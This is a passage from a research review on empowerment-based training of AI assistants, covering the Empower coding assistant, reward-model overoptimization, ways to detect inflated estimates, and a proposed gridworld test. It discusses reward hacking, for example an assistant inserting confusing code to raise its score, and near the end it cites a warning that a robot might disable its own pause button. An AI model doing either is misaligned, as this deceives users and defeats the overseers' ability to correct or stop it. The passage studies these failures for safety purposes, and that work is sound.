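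Empower starts with finished programs. It picks a random point in each one and uses a language model to calculate the probability of the text that follows. It then keeps the longest continuation for which

−log₂ p(continuation | text so far) < η

where η is a threshold chosen by the designers. The assistant trains to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.2. The first three contribute 0.13 bits in total, and the fourth adds 2.32. Ellis and colleagues used η = 0.32 in their simulations, which would stop the continuation after three tokens, before the uncertain fourth one. In their study with people they used η = 4, which would let it continue past the fourth. A threshold of 0.32 requires the whole continuation to have a probability of at least about 80 percent, while a threshold of 4 requires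 only about 6 percent. The paper's description of an assistant that "completes the obvious and no more" fits the lower threshold better.

The link to empowerment is an upper bound, since the programmer's next token cannot carry more information about the future text than the token's own entropy. Ellis and colleagues estimate that entropy from a single sample, as −log₂ of the probability that a language model gives to the token in the program, and call the result a rough approximation. For example, if a programmer writes one token 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The one-sample estimate is 0.15 bits when the common token appears and 3.32 bits when the rare one does. The estimate is right on average if the model's probabilities are correct, but nine times out of ten it is below the entropy, so it may not be an upper bound on the information the token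 carries.

In this setting, the bound also doesn't distinguish empowerment from unpredictability. The future text contains the token the programmer has just written, so the mutual information between the two equals the token's entropy. By this measure, someone typing at random is highly empowered. That does little harm when the programs in the data are sensible attempts to solve a problem, but it would matter if an assistant could influence what people typed.

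### Results with simulated programmers

The training data came from 4,138 competitive programming problems. The 2026 conference abstract by Ellis and colleagues describes the method as using human-written text, but in the 2025 experiments language models wrote the programs, including many that may not have worked. The researchers then tested the assistants on 554 new problems with a language model as the programmer. At each turn, the simulated programmer could accept or reject a suggestion and then add up to ten tokens. These are the percentages of problems solved, with the best of the alternative assistants in each case:

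| Assistant | Gemma-3-27B as programmer: Empower, best alternative | Llama-3.3-70B as programmer: Empower, best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6, 7.0 | 28.2, 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8, 10.1 | 21.8, 19.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0, 10.1 | 24.9, 17.4 |

Empower did best in all six comparisons, though its lead with Qwen3-8B and the Llama programmer is within the margin of error. The original abstract reports an average improvement of 192 percent over a fine-tuned baseline, a claim the later abstract omits. Only one comparison shows an improvement close to that (28.2 percent against 9.7). The average improvement over the same type of baseline, which was trained on 20-token continuations, is about 107 percent across all six comparisons.

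The published results don't include a simulated programmer working alone, so they show that Empower's suggestions were better than those of other assistants, but not that they were better than none. Suggestions could have done more harm than good, because the simulated programmer could not change code once it was in the program, and accepting one bad suggestion could spoil a solution. Part of Empower's advantage may have come from doing less damage than the other assistants.

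### The study with people

Eighteen people each worked on one of two short Python problems. They spent up to 25 minutes without an assistant, then up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the untrained model limited to suggestions of 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

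Participants said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more in 14 of 18 cases (78 percent, p = 0.015). They also accepted more of its suggestions (8.1 percent versus 6.2 percent) and deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 versus 12.9). They did not rate either assistant's suggestions as significantly more relevant.

The result is good evidence that people liked the Empower assistant better, but they may have liked it because it interrupted them less, which is a simpler explanation than empowerment. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. A comparison with an assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions, chosen some other way, would separate the two explanations. The study also didn't measure how much control people had over their programs.

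People can even prefer conversations that could leave them with less control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, gave thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the baseline to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. These were ratings of chats, not coding suggestions, and some people may sincerely want to defer to an assistant. Still, a 78 percent preference doesn't show that people had more control.

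### Why fixed text leaves little to exploit

Empower calculates all its scores before training begins, using fixed text and a fixed scoring model, so nothing the assistant learns can change them. The assistant also earns no reward for a high estimate, because it is trained to reproduce the selected continuations. A scoring error can make a continuation too long or too short, but training will not push the assistant toward situations where the error is larger.

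Using real programs also limits the damage. If a program does something unusual, the scoring model will normally give that part a low probability, so the continuation will stop before it. The main risk is a choice that looks routine. If most programs sort a list in ascending order, the assistant will learn to write that too, and a programmer who wanted descending order may not notice.

A fixed threshold is still a crude way to find the important choices. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) tested a related idea, in which a coding model leaves a placeholder wherever it is too uncertain to continue. With fixed thresholds on entropy or confidence, the badly placed placeholders cancelled out the benefit of the good ones. Models trained to place them did much better. Empower uses its threshold to select training data, not while the assistant is running, so the result doesn't apply directly,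 but it is a reason to doubt that one value of η will suit every kind of code.

The protection would weaken if designers repeated the process on text from the assistant's own users. If people accepted many of its suggestions, the next training set would contain text to which a similar model had assigned high probability, and that text would usually score as predictable. The selected continuations could then get longer each round, and the assistant would gradually take over choices that people used to make. This could happen without anyone optimizing the estimate, because the assistant would be shaping the data behind it.

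### What an online version could reward

Suppose instead that an assistant were rewarded during use for how surprising the programmer's next input was. It could earn 1 bit honestly by finishing the routine code and leaving the programmer to choose between two equally good designs. But it could earn 3 bits by inserting baffling code, if the programmer were then equally likely to respond in any of eight ways, such as deleting it, rewriting it or adding a line to find out what it does.

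The larger figure would be accurate, because the programmer's response determines the later text, so the mutual information is 3 bits. But the control would be irrelevant, since the programmer has eight ways to deal with a problem they didn't want. Programmers can reject obviously strange code, which limits this strategy, but code that looks right and causes confusion later would be harder to reject. Ellis and colleagues note that assistants already occasionally suggest such code without being rewarded for it.

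The same assistant could also cause an overestimate. Suppose it switches to an unfamiliar style of code in which the programmer's next token is certain, but the scoring model gives that token a probability of 1/16. The reward is then 4 bits, although the true value is 0. Retraining the scoring model on the new style would correct this error but not remove the reward for confusion.

Language models that train on their own confidence provide some related evidence. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) reports that rewarding confidence directly can improve reasoning, but warns that overconfidence may lead to reward hacking. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on their own assessments of their past actions, which they calibrated against feedback from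 the environment. They proved that training on such self-assessments is equivalent to optimizing an objective that includes mutual information. Their agents, with about 7 billion parameters, performed about as well as GPT-4o on the paper's validation tasks. This is promising for online training, but the feedback measured success at a known task. An empowering assistant is supposed to help without knowing the person's task, so it would need some other check.

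### Newer methods and newer models

Song and colleagues suggest using EELMA as a training objective for language-model agents, but warn that optimizing for empowerment can encourage agents to game the measure. In 2026, Ji and colleagues trained agents to seek states with high estimates of their own empowerment, but in simulated environments without language models. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment from stored data and measures the influence of whole skills. Its baseline is the information between a single action and a later state, which is what EELMA estimates. Both projects concern an agent's own influence, so neither tests whether an assistant would confuse a user.

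The language models in these experiments are old. Song and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3 and Qwen2.5, and Ellis and colleagues trained assistants with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Current agents are much more capable and would probably invent fewer tools and confuse the test site with the real one less often, which would make EELMA's readings more reliable. Greater capability is less reassuring for training, because a more capable assistant would also be better at finding behaviour that raises a reading, including ways of influencing what its user does next.

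## Ways to detect and limit inflated estimates

Nobody has plotted an assistant's estimate of a person's empowerment against the exact value during training, but researchers have made the equivalent plot for reward models. Chatbot developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to earn high scores from it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate it using up to 90,000 comparisons. When they optimized answers against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

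### Evidence from other learned rewards

For reinforcement learning, they found that the true score closely follows

true score = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained chatbot and the original one. The constant α governs the early gain, and β governs how fast the proxy's errors eat into it. The score peaks when log d = α/β − 1, and by e times that distance (about 2.7 times) the whole gain has gone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

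An error in the proxy does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a constant error as an example. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the achievable gain from optimizing a proxy grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to learn the proxy and K here is the permitted KL divergence, not a batch size. Once K passes about log M, further optimization brings no benefit and risks harm. More data raises the achievable gain slowly. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 percent. This curve fitted their experimental results well, although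 log M without the square root fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy.

These results apply only partly to empowerment, because Gao and colleagues kept their proxies fixed, whereas ESR's encoders keep training. Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of retraining the proxy k times during optimization, assuming that α and β stay the same. The true score would gain an extra βd log k, which by their formula moves the peak k times further out and makes it k times higher. They expect this to fail beyond some value of k, and retraining does not help with the errors that α reflects, such as random noise in the proxy. Still, the calculation is a good reason to expect fewer overestimates from a critic that updates often.

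Retraining the critic would not stop it from counting irrelevant control. A critic that counts control over lamps in the cellar is predicting its target correctly, so the problem is in the target. Gao and colleagues distinguish a proxy that mispredicts the labels from labels that fail to match what people want, and they measured only the first problem.

Empowerment also has an advantage over a reward model's score, which has no natural upper limit: one choice among six actions cannot carry more than 2.6 bits on average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows why a limit is valuable. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for moving away from its original policy, as measured by KL divergence. The paper proves that this penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.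 Some policies then get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no penalty, but do no better than the original policy.

Suppose a critic returns 1,000 bits in a rare state that the original assistant reaches once in a million steps. An assistant that reaches it once in a thousand steps raises the average reading by about 1 bit, while diverging from the original by only 0.006 nats per step. A bounded reward prevents such a large gain from so small a divergence. ESR's raw scores have no bound, so clipping them would be sensible. But a clip at 2.6 bits would still allow a reading of 2.6 bits in a hall with every door shut.

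Kwa and colleagues found that the rewards of two open-source reward models looked light-tailed, which suggests that the models' errors are too. The penalty works if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent. An assistant's errors probably aren't either, because clutter or an unfamiliar room may affect both the person's control and the critic's accuracy.

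### Checks on a trained assistant

The most direct check is to compare the estimate with the exact value in a world small enough to compute it. This detects overestimates and misrankings, provided the exact value is for the same quantity the method is meant to estimate. Suppose a person's habits give them 0.5 bits of effective empowerment, the channel capacity is 2 bits and ESR returns 1.5. That estimate is below the capacity but three times the effective empowerment, which is what ESR is supposed to estimate. Song and colleagues were able to check EELMA in the Tower of Hanoi because the puzzle has only 81 configurations. This check can't detect irrelevant control, which exact values also include, or errors that arise only in larger worlds.

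In a larger world, one can freeze the assistant, collect new episodes, and train a new critic from scratch. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how much a critic can miss when another network is trained against it. They trained an encoder to represent tweets so that the encodings revealed the writer's sentiment but hid the writer's race, which was inferred in their data from location and wording. At the same time, they trained an adversary network to recover race from the encodings and trained the encoder to make it fail. The adversary ended at 49.0 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A new network of the same design, trained on the finished encodings, reached 56.0 percent, and it reached 59.7 percent on tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training.

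Their new network detected more information than the adversary had, because the encoder had learned to push the adversary's score down. An assistant learns to push its score up, so a new critic should give a lower estimate if the old one was inflated. The estimate may also be lower because the new critic has had less training. Running the same procedure on the untrained assistant gives a baseline. If the new critic's estimate is 0.2 bits lower than the old critic's for the untrained assistant and 0.9 bits lower for the trained one, about 0.7 bits of the apparent gain are suspect.

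A fresh critic detects memorized records and errors specific to the old network's weights. It does not detect irrelevant control, and it repeats any error that comes from the formula, such as a wrong assumption about the entropy of the person's actions.

A designer can test whether the InfoNCE ceiling is affecting the estimates by changing the batch size K. When a person chooses among 16 outcomes, raising K from 64 to 4,096 increases the ideal critic's estimate by only 0.18 bits. With 128 outcomes, the estimate increases by 1.43 bits, which suggests that the ceiling at the smaller batch size was obscuring differences between situations. The test detects only this cause of misranking. With ESR, the designer would have to retrain the encoders at each batch size, because the ceiling does not appear directly in ESR's raw scores.

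Randomizing the person's actions can expose errors in two ways. In an existing log, one can shuffle these actions among records that share the same state and assistant action. The true information is then 0, so a critic retrained on the shuffled log is overestimating if it returns more than about 0. In a simulator, one can make the person act at random and observe the consequences. The entropy of the actions is then known, so a decoder tested on fresh episodes gives a valid lower bound on the information. If the critic's estimate for the same episodes is close to that bound, the estimate is not much too high.

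Acting at random also removes coincidences. Suppose a person takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is bad, and the log records the umbrella and the wet street but not the forecast. Taking the umbrella then predicts a wet street without causing it. If the person takes the umbrella at random, it no longer predicts the street. This test doesn't remove irrelevant control, though, because random presses light the cellar lamps just as deliberate ones do. Real people flying a lander or using a wheelchair could not safely act at random, so this check should be done in simulators.

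Comparing several estimators on the same episodes helps when they tend to err in different directions. InfoNCE tends to be too low when the mutual information is high, while MINE can be far too high. If their estimates diverge as training continues, at least one has become less accurate in the situations the assistant is moving toward, which may mean an overestimate or a misranking. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both would count the lamps and both could be too high if the records in a batch came from the same day.

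The only one of these checks that addresses irrelevant control directly is to give people randomly chosen goals, hide the goals from the assistant, and count successes. Du and colleagues did this with simulated people and recorded a failure if the person had not arrived within 1,000 steps. The success rate also guarantees a certain amount of information. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, if a person with one of N equally likely goals succeeds with probability p, the outcome carries at least

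log₂ N − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂ (N − 1) bits

about the goal, where H(p) is the entropy of success or failure. With eight goals, a 90 percent success rate guarantees 2.25 bits, and a 50 percent rate guarantees 0.6. This information passes through the person's whole sequence of actions, so the fair comparison is with a capacity over many steps.

If the estimate is high but the person rarely succeeds, the person may have control that is irrelevant to the goals, the estimate may be too high, or the person may be unskilled. One of the other checks is needed to tell which explanation is right. The test also misses any loss of control over goals that are not on the list. With real people, it requires many trials, about 200 with each assistant to detect a fall in success from 90 to 80 percent.

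### Restraints during training

Giving the empowerment term a small weight limits how much ordinary reward the assistant will give up for it. With a weight of 0.1 and readings between 0 and 2.6 bits, inflating the reading gains the assistant at most 0.26 units of reward per step, so it won't give up more ordinary reward than that. A small weight stopped the copilot in Lunar Lander from hovering. However, it also makes the assistant less helpful wherever the reading is right. And where every option has the same ordinary reward, the assistant's choice depends only on the empowerment term, however small its weight. ESR has no ordinary reward, so scaling its reward down leaves the best policy unchanged.

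Choosing the weight requires an outside measure of success. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a small number of true scores to decide how strongly a language model should follow an imperfect reward. For an assistant, trials with assigned goals could supply those scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that optimizing an unreliable signal less strongly does not make it reliable.

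*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes another option, which applies to assistants steered by written instructions. Optimizing the instructions for a flawed reward generally led to more hacking and a lower true reward. When a language model then deleted the passages that described the hacking, the true reward rose. A person could also make these edits, but couldn't edit a policy stored in a network's weights this way.

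#### Pessimistic ensembles

Several critics trained from different random starting points will often disagree where they are wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data and rewarded a chatbot with the lowest of the five scores, or with the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When they picked the highest-scoring of many answers, both methods eliminated the decline in true score, even with a quarter of the training data mislabelled, but the plain average did not. With reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic methods reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to remove it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

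Using the lowest of several critics' readings limits the optimizer's curse more than averaging them does. In the earlier example of a thousand equally empowering states, the highest reading from one critic was about 0.65 bits too high. With five critics whose errors are independent, the highest average is 0.29 bits too high. If each state instead gets the lowest of its five readings, the highest of those is only about 0.15 bits too high.

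However, critics for empowerment would not have independent errors. An ensemble should help with the leftover terms in raw scores, which may well differ between critics because training does not determine them. But five critics trained on the same outdated records will all be wrong in the same direction, and all will count the lamps. Pessimism may also lead the assistant to keep people away from good options it has seldom tried, because critics disagree most in unfamiliar places. Strouse and colleagues instead rewarded disagreement, which got their robots out of the first room.

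Each extra critic also takes memory and computing time, which is a bigger problem for language models than for ESR's small encoders. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for ways to measure a single reward model's uncertainty instead.

#### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a trusted policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Training breaks the correlation by taking the system into situations that the trusted policy rarely reaches. They therefore penalize the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. These are the true rewards they report, where numbers closer to zero are better:

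| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In the glucose task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the trusted one in its actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy catches such drift. The table shows the best penalty strength for each method, which would be harder to find without a way to measure the true reward.

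Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, and report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. They guarantee that

true gain ≥ r·a − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − a²)

where r is the correlation under the trusted policy, a is the gain in proxy reward, and χ² measures the change in occupancy. Both gains are in standard deviations under the trusted policy. With r = 0.9 and a = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.46 when χ² is 2. When χ² is 10, the formula allows a loss of 0.41, although the proxy has improved by the same amount.

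For an assistant, the trusted policy might be to do nothing, or to act as a human helper would. A human helper would almost never wire door handles to lamps, so the penalty would discourage irrelevant control without anyone having to list which outcomes matter. But it would equally discourage opening a door that the trusted helper always left shut.

The guarantee does not transfer directly, because it treats the true reward as a fixed function of the state and the action, while a person's empowerment also depends on what the assistant will do next. For example, four open doors give a person 2 bits of empowerment only if the robot is not about to shut them. A designer would also need to know r. In addition, Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the change in occupancy with another trained network, which has its own errors.

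#### Replacing the measure

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give up mutual information and count attainable goals instead. With the setting they used in their experiment, a person's power is

log₂ Σ (probability that the person reaches the goal)²

summed over a list of possible goals. If a person can reach any of four rooms for certain, the value is 2 bits. A choice between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two goals, is worth 0 bits because each of the four goals has a probability of only one half. The measure also takes account of limited human skill. For a person with β = 2, the noisy rationality described earlier, the best menu has about six options, since more would cause too many mistakes.

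If the list contains only the four rooms and the hall, the cellar lamps don't add to the estimate. If it contains every recorded state, each lamp counts as a goal, and the estimate again includes irrelevant control. Someone therefore has to choose the list, but nobody has to know which goal the person has.

Heitzig and Potham trained a robot on this measure in a small gridworld where a locked door blocked the person's way. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside. This result is encouraging, but they did not compare the robot with one trained on a learned information estimate.

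The measure depends on a model of the world and of human behaviour, and they warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, leading to "wishful thinking". A wrong model could rate a blocked room as open and so overestimate empowerment, as could also happen with the robot of van der Heiden and colleagues. They also expect some unwelcome behaviour even with a correct model. For example, the robot might disable its own pause button if it estimates that it is very empowering.

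### The missing experiment

A small gridworld would be enough to test whether training inflates a learned estimate of empowerment. It could have 16 squares, one simulated person and two identical boxes that only the assistant can move. The person has five actions (four directions and staying put) and tries to reach a random goal square, which the assistant cannot see. The assistant also has a button that makes irrelevant control possible. While the assistant holds it, the person stays where they are, and each of their five actions lights a different lamp on a panel. The panel is either dark or shows one lamp, so there are 10,080 states, few enough to compute the exact distribution of later states under any pair of policies.

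One group of assistants would train with ESR and another on the exact value of the quantity that ESR estimates, to separate faults in the critic from faults in the objective. All episodes should have the same length, so that a constant error cannot affect which policy is best. Every few thousand steps, the researchers would freeze each assistant, run 500 new episodes and plot the critic's estimate, the exact value, and the share of goals reached. They would also compute the person's exact channel capacity over three steps, which requires only 125 action sequences. If effective empowerment changes but capacity does not, the person's habits have probably changed rather than their opportunities.

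The ESR runs would use batches of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. The critic would update ten times per policy update, once per policy update, once every ten policy updates, or never after an initial period. The last schedule, a frozen critic, reproduces the conditions under which Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall. Ten runs of each combination would make 160. If the budget does not cover 320 runs, half of the 160 would use a version without the panel.

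| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The reading keeps rising while the exact value levels off or falls | Overestimate |
| The reading and the exact value rise together, but people reach no more goals, and this stops when the panel is removed | Irrelevant control |
| The assistant trained on exact values gives the person more influence, but the critic scores it no higher than the ESR assistant | Misranking |
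| The reading, the exact value and goal success rise and level off together | No inflation in this world |

A gap that stays constant from the start would be a harmless offset. If a growing gap shrinks when the critic updates more often, the critic was lagging behind the policy. If it grows just as large at every update rate, the formula or the network is the more likely cause. A misranking that disappears with larger batches would point to the limits of contrastive training. To make the ranking test fair, the researchers should also train a fresh critic on episodes from both kinds of assistant, because the original critic was never trained on the exact-value assistant's behaviour.

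If the objective itself rewards irrelevant control, assistants trained on exact values should also use the panel. If only the ESR assistants use it, the critic is probably overestimating the panel's value.

Encoders of ordinary size could almost memorize the experiment's 10,080 states, but no encoder could memorize every state of a real house. If the experiment finds no inflation, the researchers should therefore repeat it with encodings of only three or four numbers, and with irrelevant detail such as changing weather in the recorded state, before taking the result as reassurance about larger worlds.
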